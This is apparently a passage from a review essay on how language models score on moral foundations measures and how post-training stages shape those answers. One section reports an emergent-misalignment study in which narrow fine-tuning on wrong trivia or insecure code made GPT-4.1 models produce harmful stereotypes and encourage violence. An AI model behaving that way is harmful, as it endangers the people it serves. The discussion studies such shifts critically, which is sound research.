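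The averages also hide a lot of inconsistency. Each model judged each set twice, with the two acts in every pair swapped the second time. If a model judges one act worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, it should judge the first worse than the third. Only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices met this standard, although 10 of GPT-5.2's 12 did. Swapping the acts changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked purity second with the acts in one order and last in the other.

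People's moral judgments can also depend on the order of presentation, and the researchers do not claim that order affects models more. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes because they needed the probability of an immediate answer. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

### Severe ratings and poor accuracy on purity

The vignette studies seem to disagree most about purity. In Kirgis's study, models rated purity violations as less wrong than people did on average. In the study by Oliver and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 averaged 2.92 on purity, slightly above the human average of 2.81, while Mistral averaged 2.74, Grok 3 2.58 and Gemini 2.36. Mistral and Grok were somewhat more lenient than people on average, but the rating they gave purity violations most often was still 4, the maximum.

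Yan and colleagues' benchmark seems to show a more serious weakness. They had GPT-4o write ten variations on each of the 116 moral vignettes, then turned them into pictures in which the main character speaks. The 27 models they tested had to classify the behavior as wrong or not, identify the foundation it violated, and choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable line for the character. A model's accuracy is its average over the three tasks, and guessing would give about 0.38.

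GPT-5 had the best overall result, but its accuracy was only 0.636 on purity, compared with 0.908 on fairness, 0.827 on care and 0.697 on loyalty. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also least accurate on purity. Yan and colleagues contrast these results with the human ratings, in which people rated purity violations as the most serious, and describe a fundamental misalignment between models and people.

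This conclusion goes too far. People's average rating for purity is only 0.01 above their rating for fairness. Accuracy also measures whether a model identifies the right foundation, not how severe it rates the violation. A model that calls the frozen-chicken scenario extremely wrong but classifies it as a violation of care is marked wrong on the second task. The models often attributed violations of other foundations to care or fairness in this way. If Kurt Gray is right that purity is really about harm, some of these answers are not errors.

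The models classified more of the scenarios as acceptable, or as unrelated to morality, than people did, which is better evidence of leniency. But people are also more divided on purity than its high average suggests. In the original data, people rated the act as not wrong at all in 11.2% of judgments of purity vignettes, compared with 3.5% for fairness, so a model that excuses some purity violations agrees with a minority of people.

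### Two scenarios and three reasons for a mild rating

A model's average rating for a whole foundation does not show why the model is lenient. Suppose a model gives a rating of 1 ("not too wrong") to the employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The model may have classified the joke as small talk rather than betrayal. It may have classified it as betrayal but given that little weight, as would a person who thinks employees owe a company only their work. Or another value may compete with loyalty. Kirgis suggests honesty, which developers reward directly, and the employee is presumably telling the truth about his company.

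Honesty is a fairly weak defense of the employee, since he could have kept quiet without lying. Still, a model trained to value openness might give him credit for it. The table shows what a researcher could expect in each case.

| Reason for the mild rating | The model's answer when asked what is wrong with the joke | What should raise the rating |
|---|---|---|
| It misses the violation | Nothing about loyalty | A reminder that his colleagues would feel betrayed |
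| It gives loyalty little weight | The joke is disloyal, but this hardly matters | Very little, even if the employee owes the company a great deal |
| Honesty competes with loyalty | The joke is disloyal, but at least it is honest | A version in which he is disloyal without revealing anything true |

The last column is stronger evidence than the middle one, because a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its rating. Some of the necessary scenarios already exist. In the loyalty vignette about the American ambassador, his joke about Americans reveals nothing that anyone was hiding. If models are just as lenient toward him, honesty is unlikely to be the main reason for their leniency.

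The scenario of the man with the frozen chicken requires different tests. A model might again miss the violation and classify the act as odd but not a moral matter, in which case it should treat the act much like drinking coffee with a spoon. Or it might identify the act as degrading but give this little weight. Personal freedom could compete with purity here, since the man is alone and the chicken is his own, but honesty is not at stake.

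A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking the model how degrading the act is, how wrong it is, and whether the man has a right to do it. A model that misses the violation should give a low rating for degradation. If it rates the act as very degrading but not very wrong, its answer about the man's rights would help show whether freedom is the reason. The researcher could then change the scenario to weaken his claim to freedom, for example by making him a monk who has taken a vow of chastity.

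Having the man serve the chicken to guests would be a worse test because it adds possible victims, so a higher rating might only reflect concern for them. Ratings alone cannot show whether a model represents purity separately from harm.

### Evidence on the three reasons

No study has run this full set of tests, but several give partial evidence. Oliver and colleagues asked each model to explain every rating in one sentence, then used keyword lists and a simple statistical classifier to identify the foundation it was about. The explanations matched the intended foundation about 82% of the time for care and fairness vignettes, compared with 46% for loyalty and 32% for purity.

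These results suggest that models may often miss the intended violation, particularly for loyalty. Claude 3 explained its loyalty ratings in terms of loyalty only 32.5% of the time. Ratings can still be severe when explanations don't match the intended foundation. Mistral's explanations matched it for only 22% of the purity vignettes, yet its purity ratings were severe. Mistral may have rated these acts severely for other reasons, or described them in words that the classifier did not associate with purity.

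The exact percentages are also doubtful, because the paper reports match rates of 89% to 94% for every foundation but overall rates of only 62% to 76% for the six models. An overall rate is an average of the foundation rates, so it cannot be lower than all of them.

Other evidence suggests that models can recognize loyalty without acting on it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, published in April 2026, gives six models scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and the crime ranges from minor to critical. The researchers asked the models whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves.

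On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and answered that they would report at a similar rate. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. The closer the relationship, the less often they predicted that people would report, and the more often their explanations for that prediction mentioned loyalty. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini was given a scenario in which a person's best friend is burgling a house. It answered that reporting the friend is right, citing harm and justice, but that people would not do it, because of loyalty and the fear of betraying a friend.

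In this example, o3-mini clearly identified the conflict, including the importance people place on loyalty, but gave loyalty little or no weight in its own verdict. A burglary, though, has a victim and breaks the law, so fairness and authority both favor reporting it. A model could give loyalty no weight in such a case and still give it substantial weight when an employee makes a joke.

The researchers also compared the models' explanations with human judgments on 80 of the cases. Four annotators chose the foundations they considered relevant, and the researchers counted foundation-related words in the models' explanations. The two measures agreed fairly well on loyalty (a correlation of about 0.7) but not on care (about –0.54). The models seem to mention loyalty in many of the same situations where people consider it relevant. The care result is harder to interpret because the method counts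 words such as "assault" and "help" as signs of care, and these are hard to avoid when discussing a violent crime. Neither correlation measures how wrong the models or the annotators considered an act.

Kirgis's finding about larger models also counts against the idea that models simply miss disloyalty. More capable models generally understand short texts better, so if that idea were right, their judgments should be closer to people's. In his results, they put even less weight on loyalty. This fits better with a competing value or a low weight for loyalty, although changes in post-training could have made newer models less willing to condemn acts they recognize as disloyal.

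### Honesty, autonomy and a narrow range of values

If honesty were crowding out loyalty, we might expect models to mention honesty often when they explain moral judgments. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' verdicts and reasons with those of Reddit users on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts before the models judged them, partly so that the models would be less likely to recognize them.

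The researchers sorted the values mentioned in these reasons into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared in both lists, so the main difference is how heavily models rely on them. The table shows some of the shares.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
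| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Models mention honesty only slightly more often than people do, but they mention autonomy about four times as often. Autonomy therefore seems more likely than honesty to compete with the binding foundations. It would also apply to both scenarios, since it covers the employee's freedom to say what he likes and the freedom of the man with the chicken to act as he likes in his own kitchen.

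Neither list includes loyalty, so the models do not differ from people in omitting it. The dilemmas may not have involved it often. The human reasons also came from thousands of separate comments, and a crowd will usually mention a wider range of values than one model answering the same question repeatedly. Pooling ten models only partly solves this problem, because many assistants have similar training text and post-training.

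The models' verdicts were closest to people's when the forum's users agreed with one another and furthest from them when the users disagreed. A model can therefore match the average person on clear violations, which make up most of the vignettes, and still differ considerably on the cases where people are most likely to want advice.

### Do questionnaires and vignettes agree?

In an early study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues compared models' principles with their verdicts by giving them both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the vignettes. According to Oliver and colleagues, scores on the two did not correlate. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a gap between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments.

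Calling this hypocrisy assumes that a model has principles it fails to follow. The mismatch may instead arise because one or both sets of scores were unreliable. A score that depends heavily on the order of the options or the wording of the prompt will not correlate well with anything. Still, people's scores on the two instruments are moderately related, so the absence of any relationship in models would be a difference between models and people.

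No one seems to have published a repeat of this comparison with newer models. The closest work is by Jung and colleagues, who compared models' questionnaire scores with the advice the models gave. Giving advice is a different task from rating a violation, so their results do not show whether current models' questionnaire scores and vignette ratings still disagree.

For two models, questionnaire and vignette results from separate studies point in the same direction. GPT-4.1 scored far below people on loyalty in the questionnaire study by Costa and colleagues, and the OpenAI models in Kirgis's study, which included GPT-4.1, gave loyalty vignettes especially low ratings as a group. DeepSeek V3 scored above Norwegians on all five foundations of the questionnaire and was the strictest of the six models that Oliver and colleagues tested on the vignettes. Two models are too few to establish a pattern,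 and the studies used different prompts. A proper retest would give both instruments to a few dozen current models and check, for each foundation, whether the models with the highest questionnaire scores also judge violations most severely.

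## The same model before and after tuning

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023; later version at the EMNLP conference, 2024) was an early comparison of the moral profiles of differently trained models. The researchers gave the MFQ-30 to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3). They suggested that reinforcement learning had made DaVinci3's moral profile less like people's than DaVinci2's was. Their evidence for this is less clear than they implied, and DaVinci2 was probably not a base model.

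### Distances from nine groups of people

Each prompt contained the instruction, the answer labels, one item and an example statement that was already rated, such as "The sky is blue" with the label "very relevant". The researchers varied the example's rating to avoid biasing the results. They asked each item 50 times and took the most common answer as the score. For example, if a model answered 4 in 22 runs, 3 in 18 and 0 in 10, its score would be 4, although its average answer would be 2.8. They preferred the most common answer because an average can be a value that no human respondent could choose.

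The 50 runs provide less information than 50 independent samples would. The researchers set the temperature to 0, and the example had only six possible ratings, so most runs were close to repeats.

For the human side, Abdulhai and colleagues used published averages from 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students, each divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives. They measured a model's distance from each group by adding up the differences on the five foundations:

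distance = Σ |m − h|

Here m is the model's score on a foundation and h is the group's average, both on a scale from 0 to 5. A model half a point away from a group on every foundation would have a distance of 2.5.

| | Babbage | Curie | DaVinci2 | DaVinci3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous liberals | 6.87 | 6.10 | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.88 |
| Anonymous moderates | 4.32 | 5.15 | 1.48 | 3.42 | 2.75 |
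| Anonymous conservatives | 3.23 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| American liberals | 7.37 | 6.53 | 4.83 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| American moderates | 4.52 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 2.62 | 1.53 |
| American conservatives | 2.60 | 4.10 | 2.57 | 2.90 | 2.10 |
| Korean liberals | 5.07 | 4.70 | 3.53 | 1.83 | 2.08 |
| Korean moderates | 3.92 | 4.05 | 2.88 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Korean conservatives | 3.30 | 3.50 | 2.57 | 2.07 | 0.90 |

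Every model except DaVinci3 was closest to a conservative group. DaVinci3 was closest to Korean moderates, though Korean liberals were almost exactly as close. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training text may have had a slight conservative bias, which reinforcement learning then corrected in DaVinci3.

The conservative results could also arise if a model barely responds to the items and so rates them all similarly. Conservatives' profiles are fairly even, so any model that gives similar ratings to everything will be close to them, whatever the reason for its ratings. DaVinci2's profile was fairly flat, with care and fairness highest and authority lowest.

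The distances are too large to rule this out. A respondent who scored 2.5 on every foundation would be about 2.6 points from moderate Americans, going by the averages on the original MFQ-30 form. In this study, DaVinci3 was 2.62 points from American moderates and DaVinci2 was 2.98 points away.

### DaVinci2 and DaVinci3

The claim that DaVinci3 is further from people than DaVinci2 holds if we compare each model with its closest group, which is 1.82 away for DaVinci3 and 1.23 for DaVinci2. It doesn't hold across all nine groups. DaVinci3 is closer to five of them, further from three and equally far from one, and its average distance is slightly smaller, at 2.81 compared with 2.90.

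The distances are more informative about politics. A model's distance from liberals minus its distance from conservatives roughly measures its political leaning. A positive result means that the model is closer to conservatives.

| | DaVinci2 | DaVinci3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internet users | 2.80 | 1.26 | –1.54 |
| American students | 2.27 | 0.97 | –1.30 |
| Korean students | 0.97 | –0.23 | –1.20 |

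DaVinci3's result is lower in all three samples. On any one foundation, this measure falls only when a model's score moves from the conservative average toward the liberal one, so DaVinci3's profile is more liberal on balance. We would expect this if tuning had given care and fairness more relative weight. But we cannot tell from this measure whether care and fairness rose or the binding scores fell, and Abdulhai and colleagues do not give DaVinci3's scores for each foundation.

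DaVinci2 was probably tuned too. OpenAI is generally understood to have trained it with supervised fine-tuning and to have added reinforcement learning only for DaVinci3. If so, comparing the two models means comparing two tuning methods, and we can infer little from it about how either model differs from its base model. PaLM doesn't provide an untuned baseline either, because Google had already fine-tuned the version in the study on tasks phrased as instructions.

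DaVinci3's answers also raise doubts about the measurement. The paper gives the spread of both models' answers to the first ten questions. DaVinci2's answers varied at least a little on all ten. DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time on five questions, but on three others its answers had a standard deviation of more than a point. If the figures follow the order of the questionnaire, one of those three was the control item about being good at math, so DaVinci3's rating of that item depended heavily on the irrelevant example about the sky. The researchers acknowledge that the high confidence of models tuned with reinforcement learning made the questionnaire less sensitive, and that comparing such models with people may need further work.

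In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether prompts that changed DaVinci2's profile also changed its behavior. The model talked to a fundraiser for Save the Children. With the prompt "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which raised its loyalty score, it gave an average of $145. With "You do not like to cause harm", which raised its care score, it gave $88, slightly less than the $93 it gave with neither prompt. The experiment shows that a prompt can change the model's behavior as well as its scores, but it does not test the effect of training.

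Early studies of political opinions offer some indirect evidence about the effects of training. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can make a model's political views more extreme than the original model's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans, and found that tuning with human feedback moved models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Models that shift this way could also give more relative weight to care and fairness. But a model can change its answer on gun control without changing how wrong it rates disloyalty. The answer-option biases that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found could also explain the shift in poll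 answers.

### OLMo 2 at three stages of training

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a clearer before-and-after comparison because the institute publishes the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the final assistant. In *ROLECONFLICTBENCH*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) tested all three versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, though not with a moral foundations instrument.

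Their benchmark consists of 13,914 short stories in which a narrator has to choose between two social roles. In one story, a judge has just received a routine file for a hearing two weeks away when he learns that his son has been caught stealing from a shop. The model picks whether his role as a father or as a judge should come first, gives a reason, and names the value behind the decision. The prompt defines the ten values it can choose from, which come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

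The reasons changed considerably with training. When the OLMo 2 base model put a family role first, it cited benevolence 37% of the time. That share rose to 64% after supervised fine-tuning and to 83% in the final model. The base model also cited conformity fairly often in several areas of life, but the tuned versions did not. For decisions that put an occupation first, the share citing security rose from 55% in the base model to 82% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 78%.

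As the prompt defines them, benevolence and conformity match care and authority much less closely than their names suggest, so the result fits the predicted change less well than it first appears to.

| Schwartz value | What it covers in the prompt | Foundations it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Care, loyalty |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Care, fairness |
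| Conformity | Restraint from acts that may upset or harm others or violate social norms | Authority, and to some extent care |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Authority, purity |
| Security | The safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | Care, authority |

Benevolence is the hardest value to match to a single moral foundation because it concerns the welfare of one's own group. Schwartz's longer definition, reprinted in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Utility* (2021), describes relations within the family and other close groups as the most important part of it. A father who leaves work to help his son may be acting out of care, loyalty or both. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which sorts moral statements under both theories, assigns both care and loyalty to the statement that people have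 a special duty to support their family members. It classifies a statement about giving extra support to historically disadvantaged groups under universalism and assigns it to fairness and care.

The change in OLMo 2 could therefore go against the hypothesis. The base model relied mostly on universalism, citing it for 84% of decisions that favored a role in society and 47% of those that favored a personal relationship such as friendship. If tuning replaced concern for everyone with concern for people one is close to, it may have increased the weight on loyalty. The lower share for conformity is also hard to interpret. Schwartz connects conformity with obedience to parents, teachers and bosses, which belongs to authority. But the definition in the prompt also includes not upsetting or harming others, and it isn't obvious why harmlessness training would make a model give that less weight.

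Shin and colleagues calculated how strongly each model favored roles from five areas of life, as shares that add up to 100%. Family's share fell from 56.9% in the OLMo 2 base model to 42.9% after tuning, although the tuned model cited benevolence more often when it favored a family role. A person who put family first less often would usually seem less loyal to their family, whatever reasons they gave. The benevolence figures also cover different decisions before and after tuning, because the model did not put family first in the same stories.

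The base model's reasons may partly reflect the order in which the prompt lists the ten values. Universalism comes last, and base models can favor an answer because of its position. A preference for the last option would inflate universalism's share in the base model, and that share would drop once the model learned to answer the question. It would not explain why the base model cited conformity, which comes seventh. Testing the same stories with the values in a different order would help determine whether position affected the results.

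Alibaba's Qwen3 changed differently. When its base model favored an occupation, it cited security most often, at 36%, while the final model most often cited universalism, at 46%. When favoring a role in society, the base model mostly cited benevolence, and the final model cited universalism 64% of the time. The Qwen3 comparison is less clean than OLMo 2's because its three versions may not be successive stages of the same training. The version that Shin and colleagues label as supervised fine-tuning is a finished assistant, and the final version is a later release.

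If we read universalism as impartial care and fairness, Qwen3's change fits the hypothesis better than OLMo 2's. Shin and colleagues emphasize that both models relied on a narrower set of values after tuning, mainly benevolence, security and universalism, and attribute this to alignment training. The narrowing could also come from learning to give reasons that usually satisfy readers, since few people would object to an assistant that says it values safety and kindness.

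### Harmful fine-tuning and its reversal

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (February 2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff changed models' MFQ-2 answers by training them to behave badly. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful in many other situations. They trained some models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code, then tried to reverse the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

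The models that the paper calls "base" are the released versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI had already post-trained. The study therefore shows what happens when someone retrains a finished assistant, not how OpenAI's post-training changed the original text predictor.

Vaugrante and colleagues report scores from –0.5 to 0.5, where –0.5 appears to mean the strongest agreement with a foundation's statements. The table converts the scores for full-size GPT-4.1 back to the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale, assuming the researchers rescaled them evenly. The last two rows give the gap between the individualizing and binding averages, first with equality as the measure of fairness and then with proportionality.

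| | Released model | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Equality | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Proportionality | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Loyalty | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Authority | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Gap, using equality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
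| Gap, using proportionality | 1.4 | –0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Training on wrong trivia lowered the care score by three points, one of the largest absolute shifts in any study of models' moral profiles, and training on correct trivia restored it completely. With equality as the measure of fairness, the gap alone would not reveal this drop. It hardly changed, because the equality score rose by more than two points as care fell. With proportionality, the gap fell by more than two points and became negative.

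The model seems to have become callous, and other results support this interpretation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the harmfulness of the worst of ten answers to provocative prompts, then rescaled the ratings to 0–1. The three models averaged 0.07 before the trivia training, 0.71 after training on wrong answers and 0.43 after training on correct ones. The retrained models produced harmful stereotypes and encouraged violence.

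But the MFQ-2 scores also fit a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to give wrong answers and treated its own usual answer to each statement as the right one. In the full-size model, every score that had been above the middle of the scale fell below it, and both scores that had been below the middle rose above it. The model's responses about equality also fit this explanation. When asked directly, it now described itself as favoring inequality, yet it agreed more with statements in favor of equality. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to ambiguous items in the questionnaire.

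After training on insecure code, the full-size model scored above 4 on all six foundations, so it seems to have agreed with nearly everything. The training did not produce callous or inverted answers. The model's purity score doubled from 2.1 to 4.2, but this is not good evidence of a new concern with chastity.

Reversing the harmful training did not always restore the original profile. GPT-4.1 mini's purity score was about 2.6 before any of this training. After training on the correct trivia answers, the model scored at least 4.6 on every foundation. The researchers call this model "realigned" because it was less harmful than the misaligned version, but its purity score was further from the original than the misaligned version's.

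The most useful result for the question about harmlessness training is that several hundred trivia answers could move a foundation by three points in either direction, without any mention of care, loyalty or purity in the training data. A large difference between a base model and its tuned version could therefore come from a part of post-training with no obvious connection to harm.

### What a matched pair bundles together

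Researchers sometimes credit a kind of training with an effect without comparing models before and after it. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) found that three tuned models scored higher on fairness and liberty than 52 people did, and treated this as confirmation that RLHF was responsible. But the base models could already have scored higher than people.

A matched pair would rule that out, but it would not show which part of post-training caused the difference. The table lists the main candidates and how a researcher could check for each.

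| What the tuned model has learned | Possible effect on its scores | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| To follow instructions | Scores move away from the middle of the scale because answers now depend on the items | Require both models to pass control items under the same prompt |
| To be agreeable | Scores on all foundations rise | Include statements where agreement means less weight on a foundation |
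| To avoid moralizing | Ratings of wrongness fall, especially for acts without a victim | Compare answers to the questionnaire with ratings of the vignettes |
| To please a particular group of raters | Scores move toward that group's own profile | Train copies on the choices of raters with different profiles |
| To avoid harmful or discriminatory answers | Care and fairness rise, at least relative to the other foundations | Train a copy without the harmlessness examples |

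The effects of training for safety are not completely separate from those of training for accuracy and tone. Raters who compare two answers to a request for medical advice judge all three qualities together, and the developer may record only which answer they preferred. A model can learn all of these preferences from the same choice, so even a perfect record of the training data would not always show which examples trained it to be harmless.

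The first row of the table is the most urgent because base models have difficulty with questionnaires. One remedy is to show the base model several completed items before the real one, so that the pattern of the text makes a meaningful answer more likely. But the model may copy the ratings in those examples, so researchers would have to vary them, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their statement about the sky, and check that the answers to the real items stay much the same.

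Another remedy is to start the comparison with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Such a model can answer questions, so any further change is less likely to come from learning the format. In OLMo 2, the share of family decisions explained by benevolence rose by 27 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning and by another 19 points afterward. Learning how to answer could explain most of the first increase but is a less likely explanation for the second, which suggests that later training also changed which reasons the model gave.

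Comparing tuning stages does not isolate the effect of safety training, because developers often include refusals and other safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, and they use preference optimization to improve helpfulness and style as well as safety. A change that appears only after preference optimization could come from training for any of these three goals.

The most direct test of the second claim, that tuned models differ from their own base models, would be to give the MFQ-30 or the vignettes to both models in several matched pairs. Neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Vaugrante and colleagues did this. Shin and colleagues tested matched pairs but measured different values. Yu and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of the same models, mainly to study their internal workings. Someone may still have run the test, since the result could easily be in the appendix of a paper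 on another subject, as the MFQ-2 scores for retrained GPT-4.1 are.

None of these studies tested the third claim, that harmlessness training is the cause, by giving a moral foundations instrument to both a helpful-only model and a counterpart also trained for harmlessness. Controlled training experiments can come closer to this design because the researchers choose the training data.

Until someone makes that comparison, even a finding of no difference within a matched pair would be hard to interpret. Suppose harmlessness training raises care and fairness by one point each. Suppose the tuned model is also more likely to agree with statements in general, which raises loyalty, authority and purity by one point each but doesn't affect care and fairness, because the model already agreed with almost all of those statements. All five scores would rise by one point, so the gap between the individualizing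 and binding averages would stay the same. A researcher who compared only the gaps before and after tuning would miss the effect of harmlessness training, even though it was exactly as predicted.

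## How each training stage can change moral answers

Comparing a base model with its tuned version does not show which stage of post-training changed its moral answers. Experiments with controlled training data give better evidence, because researchers can stop after each stage and measure what has changed. If harmlessness training widens the gap between the individualizing and binding foundations, its data must favor answers based on care and fairness, the model must learn that preference, and it must apply the preference to questions that were not in the data. There is fairly good evidence that models learn preferences from training and extend them to new questions, but most of it concerns political opinions. Researchers have mostly inferred that the data favor care and fairness.

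### How a reward changes an answer

Preference optimization adjusts probabilities that the model already has. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

tuned(y | x) = (1/Z) × base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here x is a question, y is a possible answer, and base(y | x) and tuned(y | x) are the probabilities of that answer before and after this stage of training. The answer's reward is r, and a higher β gives the reward more weight relative to staying close to the starting model. Z makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. In practice, "base" usually means a model that has already been through SFT.

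Suppose that a model can call the man with the frozen chicken either "wrong" or "not wrong", and answers "not wrong" 40% of the time. That answer earns one unit more reward than the other, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.718, the new share is:

(0.40 × 2.718) / (0.40 × 2.718 + 0.60) = 1.087 / 1.687 = 0.64

After tuning, the model answers "not wrong" 64% of the time. The table shows this share for other starting points and rewards, still with a β of 1.

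| Share of "not wrong" before tuning | Reward one unit lower | Reward one unit higher | Reward two units higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 23% | 45% |
| 40% | 20% | 64% | 83% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 97% |

With one extra unit of reward for excusing the man, the model that started at 40% excuses him most of the time, while the model that started at 10% still usually condemns him. If excusing and condemning him earn the same reward, the probabilities do not change. Two developers could use the same reward and end up with assistants that give opposite verdicts because their starting models differed.

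Real training only approximates this result. Papers also define β differently. In some, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a higher β means a smaller change.

The formula can also be used in reverse. Christian and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as a tuned version of any other, and the difference between their probabilities gives the reward that would have produced the tuned one. For example, if a base model answers "not wrong" 40% of the time and its tuned version does so 20% of the time, the implied reward for that answer is about one unit lower. Researchers could calculate this for every vignette in a matched pair. This would conveniently describe the change but would not show that a reward caused it, because the calculation also works for two models with no training in common.

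### Reward models have preferences before training

The starting model also matters because developers usually build the reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma models. They gave each one 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the worst thing instead. They recorded the reward for every token in the model's vocabulary, then compared how the models ranked words that experts had sorted by foundation in the Moral Foundations Dictionary.

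On the question about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked care, loyalty and purity words lower. Each family favored a mix of individualizing and binding foundations, so the result does not show that either family has a wider gap between the two groups of foundations.

The questions about the worst thing are a useful check, because a reward model that values loyalty should rank loyalty words high as the greatest thing and low as the worst. Only the care words clearly showed this pattern, with the Gemma-based models ranking them higher as the greatest thing and lower as the worst. For authority, loyalty and purity, the family that ranked the words higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst. These models may just give such words higher scores, whatever the question. For fairness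 words, the difference between families on the questions about the worst thing was not statistically significant.

Christian and colleagues also found that Llama-based reward models preferred words about agency, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones preferred words about communion, such as "love" and "family". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the tuned Llama and Gemma models and their base models, so it must have existed before any preference training.

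To see whether more training would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own Llama- and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the two models grew more alike for about the first third of training, then stopped converging. In these experiments, largely overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

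This is strong evidence that reward models can inherit preferences from pretraining, but it covers only agency and communion. The differences in care and loyalty words may have the same origin, since communion is about relationships with others, but the researchers did not trace them. One-word answers are also quite different from judgments of an employee's joke or a girl's disobedience.

### Supervised fine-tuning sets the starting point

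SFT has no reward, but a model can still pick up whatever moral or political positions its training examples contain. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Value Drifts* by testing models repeatedly during post-training. They trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers.

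The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The models wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand and agreed with 92%.

The choice of dataset made a large difference. Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Most of the change on WildChat came in the first tenth of training.

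The models largely took on the positions in their data. In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to teach particular values, so a change in moral answers after SFT could come from data chosen for another reason.

A model's caution could also come from another company's safety training. GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training when it wrote the answers in WildChat. In a sample of 500 neutral examples from the dataset, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. A model trained on these answers may therefore learn some of GPT-3.5's caution without harmlessness training of its own.

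### Preference data with and without a contrast in values

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models with three preference optimization methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. They used two common datasets. UltraFeedback contains ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. HH-RLHF is the public version of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic's researchers collected in 2022.

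Preference optimization reportedly changed the models' positions very little, but this is truer of some topics than others. With UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the method, while support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO.

The researchers think the changes are small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar positions and differ more in length, tone or style. Under the tuning formula, if a supportive answer and an opposing one receive about the same reward, tuning doesn't push the model toward either.

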